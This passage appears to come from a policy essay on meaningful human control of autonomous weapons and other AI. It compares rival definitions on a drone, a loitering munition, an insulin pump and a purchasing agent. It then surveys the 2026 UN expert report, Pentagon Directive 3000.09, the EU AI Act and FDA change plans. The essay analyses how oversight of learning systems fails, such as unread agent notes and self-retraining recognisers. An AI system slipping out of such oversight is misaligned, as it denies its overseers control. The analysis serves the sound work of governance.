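Supporters of a ban on targeting people can cite the law's protection of the wounded and surrendering, but they still need to define what counts as targeting people. A weapon that attacks trucks will kill drivers, and an army might program it to look for trucks because it wants to kill the soldiers inside. Supporters would also have to persuade a government under invasion that it can defend itself without the banned weapons, or that it should accept the extra losses.

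Opponents of that ban would have to show that a weapon can recognise surrender and serious wounds at least as reliably as a competent soldier. The tests should include people who surrender while still holding a gun, are too badly hurt to raise their hands, or only pretend to surrender. If the weapon fails them, its makers could add an operator who has time to look at each person before the weapon fires. But they should test the operator too, because the gun at the border post already had an operator.

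## Other definitions of meaningful human control, compared on four systems

The gun at the border post was strongly supervised, yet it killed three people whom nobody had decided to kill. Anyone who finds that verdict odd can choose among several rival definitions, by philosophers, military analysts, psychologists and computer scientists. The differences between them are easiest to see on particular machines. Suppose these four are in use:

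- A crew on the ground flies an armed drone by radio. They watch its video, choose the target and fire. The drone's software does not learn.
- A loitering munition circles over an area for up to six hours, looking for enemy radar vehicles. Engineers trained its target recogniser, tested it and froze it. When it finds a match, it sends the operator a picture and dives twenty seconds later unless the operator presses an abort button.
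- An insulin pump for a person with type 1 diabetes reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose by itself, even while its wearer sleeps. Every night it also revises its estimate of how strongly the wearer responds to insulin. The wearer can switch the automation off, and a clinic checks the records every three months.
- A software agent buys supplies for a company. Its language model is frozen, but it keeps notes on suppliers and past orders and reads them before each new task. It can spend up to $5,000 on an order without asking. A manager reads a summary every Friday and can shut the agent down, but nobody reads the notes.

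### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia who sees a person in danger in the street may recognise the reason to help but be unable to go outside, so the first condition fails. If someone acts because they were brainwashed, the second fails. The paper applies both conditions to people who act through machines.

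Their first condition is tracking. A system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however much software lies between a person and the result. It must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor to find out whether children are near a target. A correct report today is not enough. Two further statements have to be true:

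- If children were present, the sensor would report them.
- If no children were present, the sensor would not report any.

The weapon must then behave differently if the answer changes what the commander has reason to do. A system that works with probabilities can still qualify if it is reliable enough for its purpose.

One good test record may not establish tracking. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures of the same kind. But most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier relied on the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The munition's recogniser could have the same fault if most of its training pictures of radar vehicles came from one desert.

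The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to act responsibly when the crash happens, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

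The same person has to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for it, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. An army that checked only that somebody understood the weapon and somebody had accepted responsibility would find both conditions met, but there would still be a responsibility gap.

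On this account, meaningful human control doesn't require a person to make a decision shortly before each attack, although the philosopher Peter Asaro and others demand one. People can also keep control by changing a machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

Surprisingly, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander has (bad) reasons to do and the commander understands it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since they think control is necessary for good conduct but doesn't guarantee it. Their view seems right if the aim is to convict the commander. But the result depends heavily on whose reasons count as "relevant". An inspector would have to decide that before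 testing whether the weapon tracks those reasons, and the two philosophers acknowledge that people can disagree about it.

Engineers can't build directly to these conditions either. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties to help them. The first extends an idea from automated driving, where manufacturers specify the conditions in which a car can drive itself. Designers should also specify the conditions in which a system morally ought to operate. For example, a hammer can be used to injure people, but that use is not acceptable.

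Second, the people and the machine need appropriate and compatible representations. If the munition's category of "radar vehicle" includes an airport's weather radar but the operator thinks it covers only air defences, the munition's targets won't match the ones the operator intends. Third, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. So the company shouldn't blame its manager for an order that the agent placed on Monday if the manager couldn't see it until Friday. Fourth, the machine's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who know they are morally responsible.

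### Informed decisions by trained people

Horowitz and Scharre start from weapons that armies already use. They think a definition that outlaws uncontroversial weapons has little chance of adoption and fails to identify what is new about autonomy. Their own definition has three parts:

1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
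3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have proper training.

The first part, like Roff and Moyes's premise, rules out someone who merely presses a button when a machine gives the signal.

Horowitz and Scharre reject two of the conditions that Sharkey's committee proposed. One is full awareness of the target area, which they say commanders have lacked since at least the invention of the catapult. The other is a way to abort the attack, which was never possible with a thrown rock. In their view, someone who launches a missile that can't be recalled may still have meaningful control if they understand how it will behave and where it will fail. Horowitz and Scharre also count the automatic defences that at least 30 countries had by 2015 as being under meaningful control. People switch these defences on and can switch them off, but don't approve each shot.

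This approach is realistic, but it means the definition can hardly rule out anything that armies have done for a long time. Horowitz and Scharre also mention the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the commander who orders a particular attack, and the designers, but do not say which of them has to make the informed decision.

### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, bear legal responsibility and take the moral decisions. They doubt that one level of control suits every weapon, and propose that states agree on "bridge rules". These rules would set what a human must do based on what a weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, a supervisor with a veto may be enough for a weapon that only defends against incoming missiles in a predictable setting.

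Where states have not agreed on such a rule, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose the targets, as at the top two of Sharkey's levels. A government that wanted a looser arrangement would first have to persuade other governments. The Red Cross, by contrast, would prohibit certain weapons and permit the rest within limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini also treat loitering, learning and swarming as reasons for more human control, since each makes a weapon harder to predict.

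They point out that armed forces sometimes want more control too. Britain's Brimstone missile originally searched an area for targets by itself. That did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

### What an effective overseer needs

More recent work concerns AI in general and usually refers to "oversight". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, and take its main purpose to be reducing risk. They hold that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if four conditions are met:

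- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them none.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to see a risk coming and choose a remedy. They don't need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails this condition.
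- Fitting intentions: they want to do the job that oversight exists to do.

The first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise their view as an equation:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

Some evidence suggests that people's sense of responsibility depends on having a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. The experiment measured what people felt, which may differ from what they could have done. But these feelings matter for tracing, because an operator who feels like a bystander may not recognise that others will hold them responsible.

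It is harder to ensure that overseers have good intentions than to give them controls. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop an ill-intentioned person from overseeing a system badly, but suggests that motivating work could make good intentions more likely.

### Classifying oversight

Three other proposals mainly classify what people do. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational measures that people take before or during use to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for what people do afterwards, or through policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or discourage new ones. Their "supervision" covers both, so it is much broader than Lambert's supervision of piloting.

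The abort button involves both oversight and control. Manheim and Homewood count watching a system in real time as "active oversight", but pressing the button is control. They accept that such boundaries are partly a matter of choice. For example, managers can describe an automated factory line and the inspector who removes bad products from it as one system or two. It matters more whether they can say which risks each measure addresses and how it might fail.

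A simple measure that they suggest multiplies three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose the Friday summary covers 90 percent of the purchasing agent's orders, the manager notices half of the bad ones in it, and the company can cancel 80 percent of those. The manager then corrects 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36 percent, of the bad orders. A better cancellation policy could raise that to 45 percent at most, while reading the summary more carefully could raise it to 72 percent.

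Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, redefine "in the loop" and "on the loop" by what would happen if the human did nothing. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, as when they must approve it. A human is on the loop if the process runs by default but they can prevent or change the result, as when they have time to veto it. Older scales of automation treat the change from approval to veto as one more small step, although it means the process goes ahead, rather than stops, when the person does not respond.

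Baum and Laux then distinguish people on the loop by when they act. Some can intervene before a decision takes effect. Some review past decisions and change how the system behaves in future. Others set limits in advance and revise them with experience, an approach that may still work for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

They reserve "human oversight" for people on the loop who are systematically prepared and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. Being a gate doesn't make someone an overseer, because a person who has to approve every order may approve them all without thinking. One person can hold both roles, but then has to check a process they are also helping to run.

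An overseer can also lose independence more gradually. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care doctor who has long used software that predicts which patients will get worse. The doctor can still overrule the software, but now thinks about danger partly in its terms and may miss the same things it does.

The last proposal came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people are assigned and trained both to monitor a system and to intervene. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An overseer could meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions and still make an honest mistake, so measuring results is a useful check on those conditions.

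Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people correct individual outputs. In the systemic layer, they look for patterns across many cases and may redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce laws and contracts. A radiologist who corrects one scan report cannot tell whether the software has been getting worse for months, so somebody else has to review the results across many reports.

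### The four systems

The verdicts below assume that everyone does their job competently and in good faith unless otherwise stated in the table. Amoroso and Tamburrini, like Horowitz and Scharre, wrote about weapons, so their definitions apply to the pump and the purchasing agent only by analogy.

| Definition | Armed drone | Loitering munition | Insulin pump | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
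| Strong supervision | Passes: the crew steers it and it does not learn | Passes: the operator can abort, and engineers controlled its training | Passes only if fixed limits bound what it can learn | Fails: nobody controls what it learns from its notes |
| Tracking and tracing | Passes: it does what the crew has reason to do, and they understand it | Passes only where a match almost always means a lawful target | Probably passes: doses follow the wearer's needs, and the clinic understands the pump | Fails: nobody responsible knows how the notes affect it |
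| Informed decisions, enough information, testing and training | Passes | Passes, even without the button, if the commander knows the weapon and the area | Passes if the tests covered its learning | Fails: the manager knows too little about what it will do |
| Human as fail-safe, bearer of accountability and moral agent | Passes: a person chooses each target | Fails unless states agree on an exception, since a veto is too little for an attack | Passes while the wearer can respond | Fails: a check on Friday is too late to be a fail-safe |
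| Effective overseer | Passes | Doubtful: the operator must judge in twenty seconds after hours of waiting | Passes by day, but depends on the alarm at night | Fails: the manager can stop it but doesn't know when to |
| Control and oversight | The crew controls it, and later reviews are oversight | The button is useful only if twenty seconds is enough | Dose limits are control, and the clinic's review may come after the harm | May be adequate for orders the company can cancel |
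| Gate or switch | The crew is a gate, so it also needs an overseer | The operator is a switch | The wearer is a gate for meal doses and a switch for the rest | The manager is a switch, mostly for future orders |
| Layers of oversight | Also needs someone to look for patterns across strikes | Also needs someone to count false matches across missions | The wearer and the clinic cover two layers | Has no real-time layer |

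### Where the verdicts differ

The munition causes the most disagreement. It satisfies strong supervision because people know what it can do and can stop it. It fails Amoroso and Tamburrini's standard, which also requires a person to make the moral decision to attack, because an operator who merely fails to press a button may not have made that decision. More testing would not settle this, since even a munition that recognised targets perfectly would still be choosing them.

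The same munition can meet the tracking condition in one place and fail it in another. Over open sea, a radar on a warship is nearly always a military target, so a weapon that responds to radar also responds to the commander's reasons. In a town, a target vehicle may be parked beside a school, which the recogniser cannot take into account, so the weapon tracks the commander's reasons only if the operator notices the school in the picture within twenty seconds. This seems better than giving one verdict for both places, because the danger is so different.

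Definitions that mention learning give a different result for the insulin pump than those that don't. A maximum dose would not be enough to make the pump's learning safe, because a dose that suits the wearer after dinner could cause a seizure after a long run. Limiting how fast the pump's estimate changes may not be enough either, because an estimate that can rise by 10 percent a week could reach about 3.5 times its original value in the thirteen weeks between clinic visits (1.1¹³ ≈ 3.45). The manufacturer could instead keep the estimate within 20 percent of the value the clinic last set, which would limit the total change however long the pump learned. With that rule, and tests showing that doses in that range are safe, the pump could meet the less demanding version of strong supervision.

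Tracking and tracing contain no such requirement, and a pump that adapts may well track its wearer's needs better than one that doesn't. But the husky problem can arise here too. Gaube and colleagues list "compression lows", false low readings from the glucose sensor, among the pump's possible failures. If the way a wearer sleeps often causes these, the pump may adjust as if the wearer responds strongly to insulin, and give too little. The wearer might notice feeling unwell, although Gaube and colleagues warn that automation can mask symptoms and make people less vigilant.

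The purchasing agent fails most of the tests, but for different reasons, so each failure may need a different repair. Control over learning requires someone to approve or limit what goes into the notes. An effective overseer needs to see what the agent is about to do. Manheim and Homewood might be satisfied with much less if every order is small and the company can cancel it, since they accept that people can sometimes correct errors afterwards at a tolerable cost, as banks do when they reverse a fraudulent payment. Their approach may be the most sensible one for an office-supplies agent. Lambert proposed strong supervision for machines that can kill, and demanding it for every system that keeps notes would be expensive.

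### What strong supervision adds and leaves out

Changing one fact about the munition at a time shows what each definition depends on. Without its abort button, the munition would fail Lambert's definition but still meet Horowitz and Scharre's. This is the same disagreement as the one over Wood's unwatched weapons.

If the weapon has its button back but its recogniser retrains itself every night on the day's recordings, it immediately fails the test of strong supervision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could also reject it, because nobody can easily demonstrate that a recogniser which changed last night still responds to the right reasons. Horowitz and Scharre could reject it because its tests are out of date. But in both cases the inspector has to infer the problem from a more general requirement and might miss it. The main advantage of Lambert's strong supervision over its rivals is that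 the inspector has to ask who approved the retraining, which the army can answer from its records before the weapon has harmed anyone.

If the army instead freezes the recogniser and gives the button to an exhausted recruit who has never seen a radar vehicle, the weapon remains strongly supervised, because the recruit has the power to intervene and nothing has changed in the programming or the learning. Sterz and colleagues would say the recruit lacks epistemic access and probably self-control, and Horowitz and Scharre would object to the lack of training. Lambert recognised that supervision can become an illusion, but he left competence out of his definition, which looks like a serious omission after the Patriot shootdowns.

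Finally, suppose the operator is alert and well trained but wants to kill civilians. The munition misidentifies a hospital's generator truck as a radar vehicle, and the operator lets it attack. This still counts as strong supervision, and it may also satisfy tracking and tracing, if the operator's reasons are the ones that matter. Of the definitions in the table, only Sterz and colleagues' explicitly excludes this operator, who lacks fitting intentions. No definition can give operators good intentions, but an army can at least examine whom it has put in charge of the weapon.

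Strong supervision also omits the reasons for which a machine acts. A weapon could have fixed programming, a known range of behaviour and a working stop button, and still be unable to respond to a surrender. Lambert partly addresses this omission in his 2022 principle that a machine must go on serving the purpose of the people who deployed it. The principle is close to tracking, but he never made it part of the definition of strong supervision. Adding it would bring his view nearer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's and give him a reason to reject some weapons that his definition allows.

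The definition also refers to "a human" without specifying which one, or how several people should divide the work. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between its two official overseers. The purchasing agent could have the same problem even if the company controlled the agent's learning. Suppose the supplier updates the language model on Tuesday, the IT department edits the agent's notes on Wednesday, and the manager reads the summary on Friday. A human has approved every change, but perhaps none of the people involved knows what the agent will buy next week. Tracing would require the company to find one person who understands the combined result and accepts responsibility for it.

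## What laws, treaty drafts and military rules require

The army that buys the loitering munition and the company that makes the insulin pump must obey the rules that apply to them, whichever definition of control is best. Few of those rules define human control, but each duty they impose concerns programming, piloting, supervision of piloting or learning. International texts on weapons deal mostly with piloting. The most detailed duties about machines that change come from an internal Pentagon directive and from regulators of civilian products.

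### The UN expert group's report

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning building blocks for a possible agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements are not a treaty, and the parties instructed the experts not to prejudge whether the elements would become one.

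EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This definition depends on whether a human operates the weapon, so it covers both a gun with a fixed program and one that rewrites its program every night, provided they can attack by themselves.

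According to an unofficial United Nations transcript of the final day, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, took the test to be what a system can do rather than what it was designed for. The loitering munition therefore seems to qualify despite its abort button, because it can dive without the operator doing anything. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode may also qualify, because the same battery can fire automatically.

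In den Bosch also explained an exception for targets that people have chosen themselves, which may be a specific group such as a particular enemy formation. Choosing a category is not enough, because the machine then decides which members of the category to attack. So the munition would fall outside the characterisation if its operator sent it against four radar vehicles seen that morning, but inside it if the operator sent it against radar vehicles in general. It isn't obvious how this fits with a test of capability, since the munition can carry out both missions.

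In EJIL:Talk!, Aurel Sari raises a different concern about the phrase "operating together". It is looser than the provisional wording of November 2024, which described an "integrated combination" of weapons and components (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). In a military network, one drone may spot a target, a distant computer may confirm it and the closest launcher may fire. An hour later, different machines may fill all three roles. Sari concludes that nobody can necessarily determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. That would be a serious problem for anyone applying Lambert's definition, because an inspector can't check who controls a weapon's programming without knowing which programs belong to the weapon.

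### What the report requires of people

A draft from December 2025, CCW GGE (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The final report calls for "control and human judgment". In another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, a reader might wonder whether software could exercise the control while a human supplied some judgment.

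The report requires this control and judgment so that armies comply with the law of armed conflict. That purpose does not by itself require a person to watch every attack. At an earlier consultation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, in den Bosch had asked delegates whether that law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages its targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly beforehand. Turkey joined the consensus on the final day, on the understanding that the references to control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, Wood's unwatched anti-tank weapon could be lawful and Lambert's minimum would be optional.

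The group came closer to dealing with learning in July than in September. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a July draft that required testing in realistic and variable environments. The draft also required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and its functions for choosing and attacking targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. If a munition retrained its target recogniser every night, an army could hardly have shown that it met these requirements without testing each new version.

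Most of that language was removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The group blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. In den Bosch told delegates, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some of them did not think the terms in that paragraph were agreed terms of the laws of war or had a shared interpretation.

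The report still contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. According to in den Bosch's later summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, these rest on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. In den Bosch had changed the draft to say "can" because it is difficult to ensure that somebody understands a weapon, but possible to ensure that it can be understood. An army could therefore meet the requirement by providing an excellent manual, even if no commander had read it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their tracing condition to catch that kind of failure.

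Turkey also recorded its view that one of the measures on control leaves room for autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". How much such parameters limit a machine that learns depends on what they include. If a commander authorises a patrol of one valley until midnight, the machine could stay within those limits and still change how it identifies fighters. To prevent that, the commander would also have to fix the criteria for a target.

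The Geneva report also refers to legal reviews, which are another way to address how weapons are programmed and what they learn. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol already requires the states that have joined it to review new weapons, and Buchan (2026) argues that commanders can also learn from these reviews how to use AI lawfully. But a review before purchase shows little about what a weapon will learn afterwards. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* uses cyber weapons, which also change over time, as a guide to when a learning system needs a fresh review. Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, understands the Geneva report as creating no common procedure, and insisted that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

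The ICRC also wanted the text to include its ban on weapons that target people and to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The second restriction would rule out autonomous attacks on a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but could be taking children to school by the time a weapon finds it. Earlier drafts had included this restriction, which would have limited piloting without requiring anyone to watch, much as the submarine commander's empty stretch of sea does.

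A commentary listed by the Lieber Institute concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law. That is close to true on learning, but it may be too harsh overall, because 128 states with very different armies now share a description of the weapons they are discussing.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Review Conference was to make the next decision when it met in Geneva that November. By September, 70 of the 128 parties, a majority, supported negotiating binding rules, according to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots that Human Rights Watch relayed. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher count. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal no matter how many others support it.

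According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's account, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for states to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. The push collapsed shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American as well as Russian opposition.

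The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The consensus was minimal, as Ziegler (2026) puts it in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Existing law still applies to these weapons, but no treaty specifies who must approve what a weapon learns.

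### The Pentagon's rules on testing and changes

American forces have more specific instructions. The Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 and kept its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but it also sets duties that an inspector can check.

Several of these duties concern programming. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them.

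The directive is less strict about supervision of piloting. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but its definition of an autonomous weapon includes both weapons that an operator can override and weapons that nobody can. Supervision mainly affects how much review a weapon needs. For example, a supervised system that defends a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack does not need approval from senior officials. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive that approval for an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

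Under the American definition, a weapon counts as only semi-autonomous if it engages individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Geneva report uses a similar phrase, which suggests that the American distinction influenced the negotiators, or at least that the United States could easily accept theirs. Both texts distinguish a specific group, such as four radar vehicles seen on a particular morning, from a general class, such as radar vehicles.

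The directive comes closest to Lambert in its treatment of change. When developers alter a system after its initial operational tests, they have to test it again to make sure its critical safety features still work. They must also look for new operating states and test each one. On a natural reading, these rules cover changes that come from machine learning. Officials must approve a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what they approved before.

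These rules would probably stop the army from letting an armed depot robot rewrite its criteria every night, because the army would have to repeat the tests each time. But the rules' references to operating states suit conventional software better than a neural network. The depot robot has the same states on Friday as on Monday (patrolling, challenging and waiting), but it now challenges a different kind of person. Testers who only checked for new states might miss this change, so they would have to compare how both versions respond to the same visitors.

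The directive also leaves unclear when a difference is substantial, and Betley and colleagues' experiment on insecure code is a reason to be strict about that. Because the directive is only department policy, a later secretary could weaken it without asking Congress or another country. Still, for a rule that governs only one country's forces, it meets much of Lambert's demand for control over programming and learning. It falls short of strong supervision mainly because it allows some weapons that nobody can stop.

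### French and Chinese lines around machines that change

In an April 2021 opinion, France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons from lethal weapons that include some autonomy. A fully autonomous weapon can change its own operating rules, including those on engaging targets, beyond the limits people set for its use, and can act without a human commander's assessment of the situation. The committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons.

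It accepted the second kind provided that a commander sets the mission, area, duration and rules of engagement. The machine may pilot itself within those limits. The armed depot robot would violate these conditions if its nightly revisions could change the rules by which it attacks. A ship's defensive gun would meet them, even when it fires faster than a sailor can react.

This differs slightly from Lambert's distinction. A machine that learned without supervision, but only within limits a commander had fixed, might satisfy the committee, while Lambert would call it innovative unless those limits covered everything it could come to do. The committee also combines two conditions, so one could argue that a weapon that rewrites its own rules is still acceptable if a commander assesses each situation before it fires. The opinion is advice, not law, but it shows that military advisers can write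 about learning in plain terms.

China has used an even more similar idea since 2018. In a position paper that April, it listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it thought the Geneva talks should address:

- They are lethal.
- They carry out the whole task without human intervention or control.
- Nobody can stop them once they start.
- They kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
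- They evolve, which means that they learn by interacting with their surroundings and expand their functions in ways that exceed human expectations.

The last characteristic is close to Lambert's "innovative" machine, and China even focuses on the same effect, which is that people can no longer reliably predict what the machine will do.

In a 2022 working paper, China again used the five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and contrasted these with acceptable ones that humans can suspend at any time. But if a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, adding a stop button makes it acceptable, however much it evolves. The armed depot robot has a stop button, so it would not count as unacceptable. Neither would a weapon that attacked only tanks, even if it learned freely and nobody could stop it.

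If a weapon had to have every characteristic to be banned, the category would be almost empty, because few armies want a weapon that kills regardless of its target. China can support such a ban with little effect on its own programmes. If any one characteristic were enough, the ban would be impossibly broad, since every rifle is lethal. A useful rule would require some of the characteristics together, perhaps lethality and unsupervised evolution, which is roughly the ban Lambert proposes.

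### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out legal requirements for human oversight in more detail than any treaty draft, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its strictest general duties are for "high-risk" civilian systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits.

Article 14 covers supervision of piloting. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence,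 training and authority. Lambert's definition leaves out this requirement.

On its own, Article 14 would permit what Lambert calls weak supervision. Other articles deal with what happens before the overseer's shift, requiring providers to manage risks, document the design, keep logs and govern the data used for training, validation and testing. Together, these duties cover both programming and initial learning.

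Under Article 15, if a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, its provider must also remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased output will influence the system's later inputs. Suppose hiring software learns from the careers of the people it recommended. If it begins by rejecting graduates of one college, it will never collect evidence that those graduates would have done well, and its bias against them may grow each year. The provider could break this loop by having the employer interview some applicants the software rejected.

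This rule addresses one way learning can go wrong. Article 43 is broader and requires a new conformity assessment whenever someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Repeating it for every update would be unworkable for systems that learn continually, so the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, included in the technical documentation and had covered by the first assessment.

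The exception fits one reading of Lambert, that people control learning by setting limits in advance. It lets a machine change without a person's approval each time, provided people have already decided how far the change may go. Its weakness is that providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, so the same company may set the limits, judge them adequate and profit from the result.

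None of the high-risk duties, including those in Article 14, apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

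### Medical devices that change according to a plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for approving changes to medical devices in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again each time.

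The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that manufacturers describe the changes they plan, set out how they will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. Changes may happen automatically and may differ between patients' devices, but each device must still serve the purpose for which the FDA authorised it.

The insulin pump's manufacturer, for example, could propose to keep the nightly revisions within 20 percent of the clinic's value. The plan would report tests at both ends of that range and explain how the pump detects false low readings from its sensor. It would also specify what happens when a revision fails a check; the pump might return to the clinic's value and alert the wearer. The FDA would then have approved the process and the limits, but no one would approve the individual nightly revisions.

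Approval of a plan needs to cover which version each update is compared with. Suppose a scanner's software finds 95 percent of tumours, and the plan allows each update to be at most one percentage point worse than the version before. Ten updates could then reduce the rate to 85 percent without breaking the plan. If the plan instead compares every update with the original version, the rate can never fall below 94 percent. An auditor who only checked whether each update had passed would miss the gradual decline.

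An army could borrow the FDA's procedure for its loitering munition. A plan might allow engineers to retrain the recogniser when the enemy repaints its vehicles, but require a fixed set of tests with ambulances and weather radars and forbid any new category of target. The analogy has limits because an army would largely be reviewing its own weapons, whereas the FDA is independent of the companies it regulates. The enemy will also try to produce changes that the plan doesn't cover. Still, the plan would let an army respond to new camouflage within days without letting the munition choose its own targets.

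### Leaders' promises of human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact is still a proposal with no agreed text, so nobody has yet defined what control would mean under it. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that independent checks would help with programming and learning if the checkers could see training records.

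Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen that November. In its account of the meeting, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

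"Involved" could mean almost anything. The Reaper operator who was still deliberating when the drone fired was involved, and so were the engineers who programmed it to fire. An earlier promise was easier to apply because it covered one decision, which very few people can make. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control either, but a system that could launch a nuclear missile by itself would clearly break the promise, while a promise about all military AI has no such obvious test.

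### Why states resist precise wording

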